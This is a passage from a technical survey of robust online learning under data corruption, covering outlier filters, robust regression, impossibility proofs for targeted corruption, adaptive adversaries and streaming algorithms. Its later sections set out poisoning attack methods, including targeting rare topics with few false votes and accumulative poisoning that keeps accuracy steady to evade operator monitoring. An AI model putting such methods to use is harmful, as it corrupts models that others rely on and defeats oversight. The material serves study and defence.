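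For gradient descent with p = 0.99, the total is about 0.005 DG_p per round after a million rounds and 0.0005 DG_p per round after 100 million.

This result suits sensors that occasionally produce extreme values, or data with naturally heavy tails. It doesn't protect against an attacker who submits moderately false data, because every gradient below the cut-off counts as clean. In one variant, outliers are unusually long inputs rather than long gradients, and an adversary can choose the labels. But false labels on ordinary inputs still count as correct when regret is calculated, so the guarantee doesn't ensure low clean regret.

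### Why absolute and Huber losses pay for the range

In random-location contamination, about ηT responses are corrupted, a constant share of the total. Van Erven and colleagues apply their first filter to this model with k set slightly above ηT. After many rounds, the averaged weights have an expected loss on honest data within 12DGη of the best possible. A gap proportional to DGη is unavoidable for general convex losses. But for regression with squared error, D and G both grow with the range of the predictions, so the guarantee can be very weak.

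Chen and colleagues asked whether regression can avoid this dependence. Let R be the largest value that a true prediction ⟨w*, x⟩ can take, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. R can be far larger than σ, as in their example of a robot arm, where some movements need orders of magnitude more torque than others even though the torque for each movement is quite predictable. An error that is small relative to R may then still be many times σ.

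Chen and colleagues prove that every convex loss must sometimes incur an error that depends on the range. This includes Huber's loss and the absolute loss, even though the absolute loss limits the pull of every false response. The proof uses a few inputs that are much longer than the rest. The following example has the same structure, with σ = 1, R = 100 and η = 0.1. The single input variable equals 0.01 in 1,999 of every 2,000 rounds and −1 in the remaining one. The adversary may corrupt a randomly chosen tenth of the rounds. In those rounds, it reports an enormous positive response if the input is 0.01 and leaves the response alone if the input is −1.

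With the absolute loss, an example pulls on the weight in proportion to the length of its input, whatever the error. The false responses exert an average upward pull of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the rare examples can pull down by at most 1/2,000 = 0.0005. The honest common examples have to supply the rest, which they do only when the weight is about 7 too high. The prediction is then off by a hardly noticeable 0.07 at the common input, but by 7, or seven times the noise, at the rare input. More data won't correct this error.

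This is consistent with the absolute-loss theorem, which requires the corruption to be independent of the input, because here the adversary tampers only with the common inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that Huber's loss attains the best possible error when the inputs are evenly spread, without rare directions in which they are unusually long. In general, however, a convex loss can leave an average squared error of at least order η³Rσ, compared with η²σ² for the best possible method. The ratio is ηR/σ, so the difference matters when R is much larger than σ/η.

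Large inputs can also help. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies regression with correct inputs and false responses that may depend on them, and notes that a large input reduces the effect of contamination on its response. For example, a response of −w plus noise gives much more information about w than 0.01w plus the same noise. An algorithm that gave enough weight to the rare examples described above would estimate w well.

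### Least squares with a limit on what it may discard

Least squares gives such examples enough influence, because an example's influence grows with its error. But outliers gain influence in the same way, so the algorithm must decide which examples to include. SCRAM, Chen and colleagues' method for a fixed dataset, alternates between two steps. Given the current weights w, it assigns each example a number a_t between 0 (discard) and 1 (keep) to minimize the sum of a_t(y_t − ⟨w, x_t⟩)². In total, it may discard only slightly more than a fraction η of the data. It then fits new weights by least squares, multiplying each example's squared error by its a_t, and repeats both steps until the loss stops falling.

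If this were the only limit, the first step would discard whatever fits worst. With a weight that is 7 too high, these would include the rare examples, which are only one in 2,000. Chen and colleagues therefore add a spectral constraint:

(1/n) Σ (1 − a_t) x_t x_tᵀ ≼ η · (1/n) Σ x_t x_tᵀ + α · I

Here n is the number of examples, I is the identity matrix and α is a small allowance that shrinks as n grows. The constraint means that, along any direction in the space of inputs, the discarded examples may contribute at most a share η of the total squared length of all inputs, plus the allowance. In the example, the rare inputs make up 83 percent of the total squared length, so the algorithm can discard at most about 12 percent of them when the allowance is negligible. The rare inputs that remain dominate the least-squares fit and restore the weight.

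The constraint works because the corrupted rounds are random. A random tenth of a large dataset contains about a tenth of the squared length in every direction, so discarding exactly the corrupted examples satisfies the constraint with high probability. If an adversary chooses the rounds, the constraint does harm. Suppose a café has 50 of the 1,000 ratings in a dataset. At a contamination rate of 5 percent, the algorithm can discard only two or three of the café's ratings, plus an allowance that is considerable in so small a dataset. If all 50 are false, the algorithm must keep most of them. Chen and colleagues prove that no other method could handle this kind of adversary either.

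An algorithm that alternates between two steps can stop at a solution that isn't the best one overall. Chen and colleagues show that every stopping point is still good enough if η is below one third. At one third, if the corrupted responses all follow a false linear model, the algorithm may converge to that model, keeping all the corrupted examples and discarding half of the honest ones. Between one third and one half, Chen and colleagues use sum-of-squares programming, which requires more computation. At one half, the true model and a false one can each explain half of the data, so no method can tell which is true.

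### From a fixed dataset to a stream

In a stream, the adversary can choose each input based on everything that has happened so far, including the learner's predictions. The online version keeps predicting with weights w and checks them by running the fixed-dataset algorithm on recent examples to get a second set of weights, w̃. If w and w̃ give nearly the same predictions on the recent inputs, w has been accurate and the learner keeps it.

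If w and w̃ disagree, w has probably been wrong, since w̃ is accurate on these inputs with high probability. The disagreement also gives a flat boundary that separates w from the true weights, so the learner can rule out all weights on w's side. Each such update shrinks the region that can contain the true weights, which limits the number of updates. When there are too many input variables for this method, the learner instead takes a gradient step that brings its predictions closer to those of w̃, and the standard regret bound for gradient descent limits the number of steps.

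The learner can handle inputs chosen to confuse it without ever having to find the true weights. An adversary may avoid certain kinds of input for a long time, leaving the weights for them wrong, but no prediction depends on those weights until such inputs arrive. When they do, w and w̃ disagree and the learner makes a correction.

With high probability, the clean regret over T rounds is at most, up to a constant,

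σ² η² log(1/η) · T + lower-order terms

The lower-order terms depend on R, σ, η and the number of input variables, and they grow more slowly than T. The main term doesn't depend on R. At a contamination rate of 5 percent, it is 0.0075σ² per round, which corresponds to a typical prediction error of 0.09σ. This error can't be reduced much, because even estimating a single average under such contamination leaves an error of order ησ, here 0.05σ.

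The lower-order terms may become negligible only after a very large number of examples. The bound for a fixed dataset includes the term η^(1/4) R (log d / n)^(1/4), where d is the number of input variables (assuming d is smaller than n). If η is 5 percent, d is 1,000 and R is 10σ, this term shrinks to the size of the main error after roughly 60 million examples, ignoring constants. If R is 100σ, it takes about 600 billion examples. These figures come from the guarantee, and the algorithm may well do better in practice. But the guarantee needs the most examples when R is far larger than σ, the situation Chen and colleagues set out to handle.

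### Learners that see only the outcome of their own action

A system that chooses which advertisement to display faces a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees some information about the situation before it picks one of K actions. Chen and colleagues convert their regression method into an algorithm for this problem, with a clean regret of about ση√(K log(1/η)) · T plus lower-order terms. For ten actions and a contamination rate of 5 percent, the main term is 0.27σ per round before constants, so corruption does more harm than in regression. They mention click fraud by malware that takes over users' accounts as an application. Chance might decide whose device is infected, but the model assumes that each round is corrupted independently at random, and an infected account would send false clicks repeatedly. Other work limits the total amount of corruption instead. In a model that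 Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced in 2018, nature draws the rewards at random and an adaptive adversary then changes them, within a budget for the sum of all changes, so corruption can be targeted. But if the adversary shifts 1 percent of the rewards by one unit each, the budget has to grow in proportion to T, and a regret bound that rises with the budget then allows a constant amount of regret per round, as with k outliers. Recent work in this line has also tried to reduce computation. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) applies Huber's loss to prediction errors divided by an adjustable scale, and handles both corruption and heavy-tailed noise with a constant amount of computation per round.

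### When each state depends on the last

In the regression proofs, the noise in one honest response is independent of the noise in the others. Many sensor streams are different, because each observation is both the outcome of the previous state and the starting point for the next one. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi consider a state x_t made up of n numbers that evolves according to

x_{t+1} = A x_t + noise

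and try to estimate the matrix A from a single recording of T states. An adversary replaces s of the recorded states with arbitrary values, at positions that it has to choose without looking at the data. Each false state spoils two transitions, the one into it and the one out of it.

Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi's estimator first drops every transition that contains an extremely large value. It then fits A by least squares, with an adjustable correction for each remaining transition and a penalty on the correction's length that makes most corrections zero. This is equivalent to applying Huber's loss to the length of each transition's error. They prove that the total squared error in A is at most of order m/T + ns/T, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of non-zero entries in A. The proof requires the system to be stable, meaning that the influence of past states dies away. They describe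 this as the first such guarantee for a single adversarially corrupted recording.

If the false states are a fixed share of the recording, the second term doesn't shrink as the recording gets longer. The theorem also requires T to exceed a multiple of m²s. In Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi's experiments m was 150, so even without the other factors in this condition, the theorem allows fewer than one false state per 22,500 observations. A remark after the theorem gives a milder condition that omits s, but it would still require more than 22,500 observations. The experiments used at most 800 observations, with up to 10 percent of them corrupted, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They regard the factor m² as a by-product of their method of proof.

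The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. The false values were drawn from a very heavy-tailed distribution and placed at random positions. The error declined as the recording grew for all but one of the robust estimators. At 10 percent corruption, the most accurate results came from estimating A and the set of false states together, a method for which there is no theorem.

All of these estimators need the complete recording, so they don't learn online. In the model, the adversary falsifies the record of a state but doesn't change the system itself. The equation therefore doesn't cover a recommender that learns from a false rating and then displays different items, which changes the next genuine ratings.

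### Computing cost and scale

None of these four groups has run its algorithm at the scale of a deployed model. Van Erven and colleagues offer proofs without experiments, as do Chen and colleagues. Zhang and Cutkosky illustrate the problem with a one-variable simulation and note that their work involves no deployable systems or datasets. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi estimated 2,500 coefficients on a single computer in their experiments.

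SCRAM would be hard to scale up. Each time it chooses which examples to keep, it has to solve an optimisation problem with one unknown per example and a constraint on a matrix with a row and a column for every input variable. With a million input variables, this matrix has a trillion entries. Chen and colleagues prove that the running time grows polynomially rather than exponentially, but it could still be far too slow.

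The filter for long gradients needs little memory or computation by comparison. It stores k + 1 numbers, and its own computation per round grows only with the logarithm of k, so an operator could easily add it to a large neural network. But the guarantee wouldn't hold there, because it requires convex losses and a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights.

Even for a convex model, the filter does little to separate false yes-or-no votes from honest ones. Under the logistic loss, which is common for such data, the gradient is never longer than the input, whichever way the user votes. A false vote on an ordinary input therefore passes the filter as easily as an honest vote to which the model had assigned a low probability.

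## Proofs of what fails when an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt

The regression guarantee of Chen and colleagues holds because the rounds are corrupted at random. They also use an example with a single weight to prove that no similar guarantee is possible if the adversary chooses which rounds to corrupt.

### A slope that no method can recover

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples. The input x is 0 in 900 of them and 1 in the other 100, and each uncorrupted response is w·x plus ordinary noise. The true slope w is either +10 or −10. When x = 0, the response is only noise, so only the other 100 examples carry information about w. An adversary who may corrupt 10 percent of the responses can replace all 100 of those responses with pure noise around 0, so that the data have the same distribution under either slope.

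A learner that picks a slope of 0 is wrong by 10 on a tenth of the inputs, so its average squared error is 0.1 × 10² = 10. A learner that picks +10 has no error if that is correct and an average squared error of 40 if the true slope is −10. Whatever slope the learner picks, its average squared error is at least 10 for one of the two possible true slopes. In general, if the true slope is +R or −R and the adversary may corrupt a share η of the responses, the unavoidable error is of order ηR². More examples in the same proportions don't reduce it. The proof covers every method that uses these data alone, including any future filter or robust loss. A few informative examples from a trusted source would reveal the slope's sign.

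If the 100 corrupted responses are chosen at random, about 90 of them fall on examples with x = 0, where they have no effect on the slope estimate. About ten fall on informative examples, leaving the other 90 informative examples true. In a large sample, the median of the informative responses is then within about 0.14 noise standard deviations of the true slope, however extreme the false responses are. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error is about 0.002 instead of 10.

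The adversary doesn't need its whole budget, because reversing the sign of 50 of the 100 informative responses is enough. Half of the 100 then fit a slope of +10 and half fit a slope of −10, whichever slope is true.

The filter of van Erven and colleagues tolerates outliers at chosen positions, which is consistent with this result because their bound counts only the honest rounds. When the adversary falsifies all 100 informative responses, every honest round has x = 0, where the slope doesn't affect the prediction. A learner with entirely the wrong slope therefore has zero regret on the honest rounds. Chen and colleagues also count the corrupted rounds, so their measure includes the error caused by the wrong slope.

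### False inputs at random positions

If the adversary can rewrite inputs as well as responses, the same problem arises even when the examples to corrupt are picked at random. Of 100 randomly picked examples, about 90 have x = 0. The adversary changes their inputs to 1 and gives them responses around −10 if the true slope is +10, or around +10 if it is −10. It can turn the other ten or so, which are informative, into harmless examples with x = 0. About 90 genuine informative examples remain, so the data again fit both slopes equally well. The genuine and fake informative examples balance for any contamination rate η, because each group makes up a share η(1 − η) of the data.

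Many earlier papers allow corrupted inputs but assume that the uncorrupted inputs are evenly spread. A common version of this assumption requires that, in every direction, the average fourth power of the input is at most a moderate multiple of the square of its average second power. The ratio is 3 for a normal distribution centred on zero, 10 for an input that is 1 in a tenth of the examples and 0 otherwise, and 1,000 for an input that is 1 in only one example in a thousand. Chen and colleagues conclude that no method can handle corrupted inputs when the data contain rare features or the contamination rate is large.

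This matters for deployed systems because people choose what their reviews and messages are about. If poor screening lets hostile people control a random tenth of all accounts, they can still use all of those accounts to write about the same café.

### The limit of one half

Even if the adversary can change only responses, and only at random positions, no method works at a contamination rate of one half, because a true and a false linear model can then explain the data equally well. Chen and colleagues point out that finding both models, so that someone else can choose between them, can be computationally hard even without noise.

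The limit applies to data that are all equally suspect. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) give each example its own known probability of corruption. Estimation is generally impossible if every probability is at least one half, but a small trusted set can make it possible again. For the average of a bounded quantity, they show that a simple rule achieves the best possible accuracy up to a constant factor. The operator picks a cut-off t, uses only the examples whose corruption probability is at most t, and chooses t to minimize

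1/(number of examples used) + t²

Suppose 100 examples each have a 1 percent chance of corruption and another 10,000 each have a 20 percent chance. The expression equals about 0.010 with the 100 alone and about 0.040 with all 10,100, so the operator should ignore the 10,000, which are 99 percent of the data. The rule requires at least rough estimates of these probabilities, for instance from each source's past record. An attacker who builds up a good record before misbehaving would make those estimates wrong.

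### A small share of the stream, most of a topic

In the slope example, the adversary corrupts 10 percent of all responses but 100 percent of those that bear on the slope. This local contamination rate makes recovery impossible. Chen and colleagues' theorem concerns a linear model with one weight. It does not prove that the same happens to a topic in a larger model, but that inference is sound if examples on other topics carry no information about the topic under attack, as the examples with x = 0 carry none about the slope.

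If a topic makes up a share p of the stream, an adversary can corrupt half of that topic's examples by falsifying a share p/2 of the stream. The table applies this to a stream of a million examples. Its last column gives the average squared error that no learner can guarantee avoiding when the true slope is either +10 or −10.

| Topic's share of the stream | Examples on the topic | False responses needed | Share of the stream falsified | Average squared error |
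|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 0.05% | 0.1 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 5 | 0.0005% | 0.001 |

An attacker who can only add examples must add as many as there are honest ones, which is twice the number in the third column. An attacker would need very few user votes to teach a model a false fact about an obscure person.

The learner's error on the topic is as large in the last row as in the first. The average error falls only because the topic becomes rarer. If the noise has a variance of 1, an operator who monitors average accuracy will hardly notice an extra error of 0.1 and certainly won't notice 0.001.

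When the local rate is below one half, the damage is limited but grows with the rate. Suppose the learner uses the median of a topic's responses, and the adversary replaces the lowest responses with enormous ones. This shifts the median by 0.13 noise standard deviations at a local rate of 5 percent, 0.67 at 25 percent, 1.28 at 40 percent and 2.33 at 49 percent. Above one half, the shift has no limit.

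In practice, topics overlap. If a model uses one shared weight to predict ratings for all branches of a café chain, honest ratings of any branch help set that weight, and the attacker's fake ratings have to outnumber the honest ratings from all branches combined. But a successful attack also changes the predictions for every branch.

Massart noise, a standard assumption for yes-or-no labels, excludes local attacks. The probability that a label is wrong may vary between inputs, but for every input it stays below a fixed limit under one half. A group of users who all downvote correct answers on one subject would violate this assumption. Chen and colleagues describe Massart noise as the classification counterpart of their own model, because the adversary controls only a random share of the labels. Some algorithms can learn under Massart noise without requiring evenly spread inputs.

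### Does it matter whether the adversary sees the data?

One line of research seems to show that an adversary gains little from inspecting the data, although for some algorithms the gain is initially very large. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* gives the example of an algorithm that examines a long series of fair coin tosses and accepts if the number of heads is divisible by 100. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and alter a few tosses to get either answer, whereas an oblivious one, which has to fix a rule in advance, can hardly change the chance of acceptance.

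The remedy is to run the algorithm on a random part of a larger sample, so that the adversary can't control the exact number of heads in it. The paper proved that this works for every algorithm if the adversary can only add examples. It also proved that statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages, need no remedy. It conjectured that the remedy also works for other types of corruption, and Blanc and Valiant proved this in 2024.

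Their theorem concerns any algorithm A that uses n examples, and any pass-or-fail test of its output. The modified algorithm runs A on n examples picked at random from m. An oblivious adversary can raise the probability that A's output passes the test up to some maximum, and an adaptive adversary can do the same to the modified algorithm. The two maximums differ by at most ε if m is of order

n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴

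where d is the number of different values that a single example can take once the adversary is allowed to alter it. If the adversary can only flip yes-or-no labels, d is 2. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula then gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constants. A stream of a million examples per second would take about 150 years to supply them.

The fourth power may be more than the problem requires, but some increase in the number of examples is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant prove this with the task of estimating how many different items a source produces when all are equally likely. The estimate relies on repeats. If 1,000 draws contain a few repeats, the source probably has on the order of a million items. An oblivious adversary who deletes a share of the data can't know which items will repeat, but an adaptive one can delete exactly the repeats. Up to logarithmic factors, the task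 takes about 1,000 examples against the oblivious adversary and about a million against the adaptive one, so the number needed against an adaptive adversary can grow at least as fast as the square of the number needed against an oblivious one.

The difference can be infinite when the range of possible values is unlimited. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious adversary adds examples, but cannot estimate from a sample of any size when an adaptive adversary adds them. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's formula, which becomes infinite when d does. Lechner and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived.

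### What an oblivious adversary can still do

The equivalence doesn't help against targeted corruption, because an oblivious adversary can already target the informative examples. With η = 0.1, the rule "if x is 1, replace the response" alters a tenth of the data, which is exactly what Blanc and Valiant's budget allows. An oblivious adversary can therefore follow the strategy of the slope example without seeing the data, as long as it knows that informative inputs have x = 1. The theorem means that inspecting the sample adds little to the power of an adversary who can already make the task impossible.

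Randomly sampling the data doesn't lower the local contamination rate. If a dataset of 1,000 ratings includes 50 for one café, all of them false, a random tenth of the dataset will contain about five ratings for the café, all false.

The proof depends heavily on a fixed source of data. Blanc and Valiant give the example of fair coin tosses and an adversary who may alter half of them. The adaptive adversary flips whichever side came up less often, so the tosses become all heads or all tails, and nobody can tell in advance which. No single oblivious rule produces this pattern, but an oblivious adversary could toss a coin beforehand to choose between "make everything heads" and "make everything tails". An algorithm that withstands each rule also withstands a random choice between them. The theorem shows that, after random selection, every adaptive attack looks approximately like a random choice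 among oblivious ones.

The theorem also covers malicious noise, a model in which examples arrive in sequence and the adversary fills randomly chosen positions after seeing all earlier examples. But the algorithm runs only once, on the whole sample, so its output can't affect the data. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* notes that "adaptive adversary" has a different meaning in online learning, where the adversary changes the inputs in response to the algorithm's earlier behaviour. A person who reads a chatbot's answer and then decides how to rate it is adaptive in this sense.

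### When the stream reacts to the output

Some algorithms summarize a long stream in a small memory, for example by estimating how many different items it contains. Such a summary can need much more memory when the adversary can react to the algorithm's outputs. *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (2021) describes a problem that requires a memory of at least w against an adversary who sees the outputs, but only of order (log w)² against one who fixes the stream in advance. If w is a million, (log w)² is roughly 400, ignoring constants. The proof relies on limits to adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst chooses each question about a dataset after seeing the previous answers. A small-memory algorithm that withstood the reacting adversary could be used to answer more questions than those limits allow. The survey *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming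 Algorithms* (2026) presents the same construction as proof that the two settings differ.

The problem in that proof is artificial, and for more natural problems the size of the difference is unknown. *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal, 2025) discusses estimating the sum of the squared frequencies of all items in a stream where users can both insert and delete. If the stream is fixed in advance, an algorithm can do this with memory that grows with the logarithm of the stream's length. Against an adversary who reacts, the best known algorithms need memory that grows with about the length to the power 0.4. For a billion updates, these figures are about 30 and 4,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Nobody has shown that the larger figure is necessary.

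The algorithm has to summarize whatever arrives in these streams, and the adversary uses the outputs to find inputs on which the algorithm's random shortcuts fail. The results show that a guarantee for a stream fixed in advance may not hold once people can see the outputs and respond. They don't measure the harm from poisoning, because no example in these streams is false.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also show how to make many ordinary algorithms robust, with modest overhead, against an adversary that remembers only the latest output. If the adversary can also store k bits, their bound on the algorithm's memory grows in proportion to 2ᵏ. Ten bits multiply the bound by 1,024, and a hostile user can easily store more than that.

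### Little memory and a hostile order

Limited memory also makes it harder to remove outliers. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to estimate the average of a stream of vectors, each with d numbers, when a small share of the distribution is corrupt. Earlier methods with comparable accuracy needed memory for on the order of d² numbers. The new method needs memory for about d, up to logarithmic factors. If d is a million, that means storing a few million numbers or more, depending on those factors, instead of a trillion.

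The method relies on the fact that outliers can't shift the average far without increasing the spread of the data in some direction. The algorithm looks for a direction with too much spread, applies a filter that reduces the weight of examples far out along it, and repeats the search on what remains. To reapply a filter later, it has to store only the direction and a few numbers, not the examples. Ordinary versions may need about d filters, which again require memory of order d². Diakonikolas and colleagues use a version that needs far fewer. Since a stream passes only once, the algorithm builds each new filter from fresh examples that have gone through all the earlier filters.

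The algorithm uses less memory but needs more data. When the honest data have normal-like tails, it needs on the order of d²/η² examples, whereas d/η² would be enough without a memory limit. For d = 1,000 and η = 0.1, that is about 100 million examples instead of 100,000. The same method gives a single-pass algorithm for linear regression that works even when the adversary corrupts inputs as well as responses. This algorithm requires evenly spread inputs, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility result for rare features.

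The algorithm builds its filters from successive parts of the stream, so all parts must have the same distribution. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that every example is drawn independently from one corrupted distribution. An adversary who controlled the order could send one kind of outlier while the algorithm was building its filters and a different kind afterwards. They don't know of any single-pass algorithm that withstands an adversary who chooses both arbitrary outliers and the order of the examples, even with a memory only somewhat below d², and they leave open whether a memory of about d could be enough. Their approach does work if the algorithm can go through the same data several times, which is possible for an operator who stores the data and retrains every night but not for a purely online learner.

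The question still appears to be open. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (2023) finds the direction in which uncorrupted data vary most, using little memory, but again assumes independent draws from one contaminated distribution. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) adapts a faster mean-estimation method to streams, under Huber's weaker form of contamination.

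*Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (2022) comes closer to letting an adversary choose the order of the data. Its adversary can inspect all the samples and replace some of them, as long as the corrupted share never exceeds η, where η is below 1/16. But each sample is a single number, so the learner doesn't face the difficulty of storing many directions. The running limit also protects the learner early on. At η = 5 percent, the adversary can corrupt at most five of the first 100 samples, but after 10,000 uncorrupted samples it can corrupt more than 500 in a row.

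## Attacks that plan ahead or move slowly

In the earlier example, all 100 false readings were 20, so the estimate could not go beyond 20. An attacker who can see the current estimate can do more damage by setting each false reading 10 above it. With squared loss and a step size of 0.1, each reading then raises the estimate by 1, so ten readings take it from 10 to 20 and 100 take it to 110. Each reading differs from the model's prediction by only 10, so a filter that tolerates errors of that size accepts them all.

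The effect of a false example can also depend on its position in the stream. Under this update rule, the last reading has a weight of 0.1 in the final estimate, while a reading 44 places earlier has a weight of about 0.001. In a running average, every reading has the same weight. How much an attacker gains from timing therefore depends on the update rule and on whether the attacker cares about the model's errors throughout the stream or only at the end.

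### Attacking the final model or every model along the way

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguish two attacker goals. A semi-online attacker wants the model to perform badly at the end of the stream, which makes sense if the operator deploys only the final version. A fully-online attacker wants errors throughout, which makes sense if people use the model while it is still learning, as with a tool that predicts share prices. If f(w) measures the harm done by weights w, the semi-online attacker maximizes f(w_T) and the fully-online attacker maximizes the sum of f(w_t) over all rounds.

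The attackers' names describe only their goals. Both attackers know the whole stream in advance, as well as the learning algorithm and any defences. Each may rewrite up to K examples. The learner forces every input into the range from −1 to 1, so the attacker can't use huge inputs.

There are about 10⁵⁵ ways to choose 40 positions in a stream of 400, so the attacker can't try them all. Wang and Chaudhuri instead calculated how a small change to each example would affect the weights through all the later updates, then changed examples in the most harmful direction. They tried three ways of choosing positions: repeatedly picking the example with the largest effect, altering one consecutive run, and altering a run at the start and then examples at regular intervals.

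They tested these attacks on logistic regression, with streams of 400 examples from synthetic data, images of digits and footwear, and a spam dataset. On all but the synthetic data, the attacks were highly effective and did more damage than flipping labels or an attack designed for a fixed dataset. The first two ways of choosing positions worked best for the semi-online attacker, and the third for the fully-online attacker.

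When the step size was constant or shrank slowly, semi-online attacks concentrated on the end of the stream, where later examples could no longer undo the damage. Fully-online attacks mostly started early. When the step size shrank in proportion to 1/t, making the first step 400 times as long as the last, both kinds of attack concentrated on the start, and the learner was most vulnerable. Shrinking steps protect a model from late attacks, but if they shrink this fast, the model depends heavily on its first few examples. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the weights from the second half of the stream so that a few examples can't dominate, but they didn't test this.

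### Poisoning as a control problem

A real attacker doesn't know which examples other people will send next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore treat poisoning as a control problem, similar to steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. The state consists of the model's current weights θ and the next genuine example z. The attacker's action is to replace z with another example a. The cost of each round is

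λ · (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from z to a)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal. The attacker tries to minimize the total cost over time, with later rounds counting slightly less.

The attacker can't see future examples, so it uses past ones to simulate how the stream might continue. It works out the best sequence of changes for that simulation, makes only the first change, and plans again when the next genuine example arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, which learns a general rule for choosing changes and so doesn't have to plan again for each example.

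In their synthetic test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1. The learner started from −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push its estimates to −3 and +3. The table gives the total cost over 500 examples.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Minimizes only the current round's cost | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead without knowing the future | 1,265 |
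| Uses the rule learned by reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Knows the whole stream in advance | 1,256 |

Knowing the future improved the attacker's results by less than 1 percent here. The planning attackers made large changes early on, which counted heavily against them, and then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. The short-sighted attacker never made these large early changes. On ten real datasets, planning matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven where it looked 80 examples ahead. On the other three, the time limit allowed it to look only 20 ahead, and it did less well. The limit was 24 hours for 300 examples, or nearly five minutes each.

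Zhang and colleagues also prove that the attacker's disadvantage shrinks as it collects more data, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. But with their discount factor of 0.99 and a dataset of 1,000 distinct examples, the bound doesn't rule out even the worst possible result for the attacker until it has seen about 14 million examples. The attackers in the real-data tests had 1,000 examples beforehand, so the evidence that they come close to the optimum is experimental.

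The attacker in this model may alter every example, so the contamination rate η can reach 100 percent even though most of the changes are small. Guarantees that assume a small η don't cover this case. But the attacker has to intercept honest data before it reaches the learner, which someone with an ordinary user account can't do.

### Accuracy that holds and then collapses

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, calculated how far such an attack gets in the long run if the attacker changes only labels. They use a teacher-student model, a standard tool in the theory of learning. A "teacher" with fixed weights supplies the correct responses, and a "student" of the same form learns from them. The attacker has its own target function and replaces each correct response with a mixture:

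false response = (1 − a) · correct response + a · target response

For a linear model that learns from very large batches, the student's weights end up as the same mixture of the teacher's weights and the target's. The attacker's total penalty is proportional to (1 − a)² for missing its target plus C·a² for changing the labels, and it is smallest when a = 1/(1 + C). Margiotta and colleagues call 1/C the attack strength.

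Suppose the attacker wants the opposite of every correct answer. The student's weights are then 1 − 2a times the correct ones. When a is 0.49, the weights are only 2 percent of their proper size but still have the right sign, so a classifier that uses only the sign is always correct. When a is 0.51, the sign is reversed and the classifier is always wrong. Accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero as a passes 0.5, which corresponds to an attack strength of 1. (The paper's formula for accuracy swaps the two cases, but its text agrees with this calculation.) An operator who monitors only accuracy gets no warning before the drop, but monitoring the size of the predictions as well would show them shrinking.

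An attacker that must use the same *a* for a whole batch does better with smaller batches, because it can fit *a* more closely to a few examples. At an attack strength of 1, the student ends up on average 75 percent of the way to the target with batches of one example, 55 percent with batches of ten, and 50 percent with very large ones. With batches of one, the average student passes the halfway point at an attack strength of only one third. If the attacker can set *a* separately for each label, the student ends up 75 percent of the way to the target whatever the batch size.

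An attacker who controls only some of the labels has to change each one by more. With a tenth of the labels in large batches, reaching the halfway point requires a = 5, which means responses with the wrong sign and nine times the correct size. This is possible for numerical responses if their size isn't limited. A user who can only press thumbs up or thumbs down can't go beyond a = 1, so they need to control half of the labels to reach the same point.

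Margiotta and colleagues found that a simple attacker who looks only one step ahead did almost as well as an all-knowing one, while the short-sighted attacker of Zhang and colleagues achieved very little. The results differ because Zhang and colleagues' attacker minimizes its objective for the current round only, while Margiotta and colleagues' attacker multiplies the damage at the next step by a factor, about 50 in their linear example, that reflects how long a change to the weights lasts. The attacker finds this factor by running simulations on past data, so its method includes some planning. After that, each decision takes little computation, so an attacker could keep up with a faster stream than in the tests that allowed five minutes per example.

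They observed the same sudden collapse on real images, with both logistic regression and neural networks. In the two larger networks, only the last layer was learning. The streams contained no drift, the learners had no defences, and each run lasted 100,000 batches, which gave the attacker plenty of time.

### Batches that prepare a later one

Operators often monitor a model's accuracy and stop training if it drops. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack meant to evade this monitoring. The attack keeps accuracy within its normal range over many updates while making the model sensitive to one later batch, the trigger.

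The attack exploits the way one update affects the model's performance on other data. After a step of size β on the trigger batch, the loss on ordinary test data is approximately

old loss − β · (gradient on test data) · (gradient on trigger batch)

Normally the gradients on the trigger batch and on other data point in similar directions, so learning from one batch also improves performance on other data. The attacker alters the preceding batches so that these gradients point in opposite directions while the model keeps its accuracy. A step that reduces the loss on the trigger batch then increases it on other data, even if the trigger batch is completely genuine.

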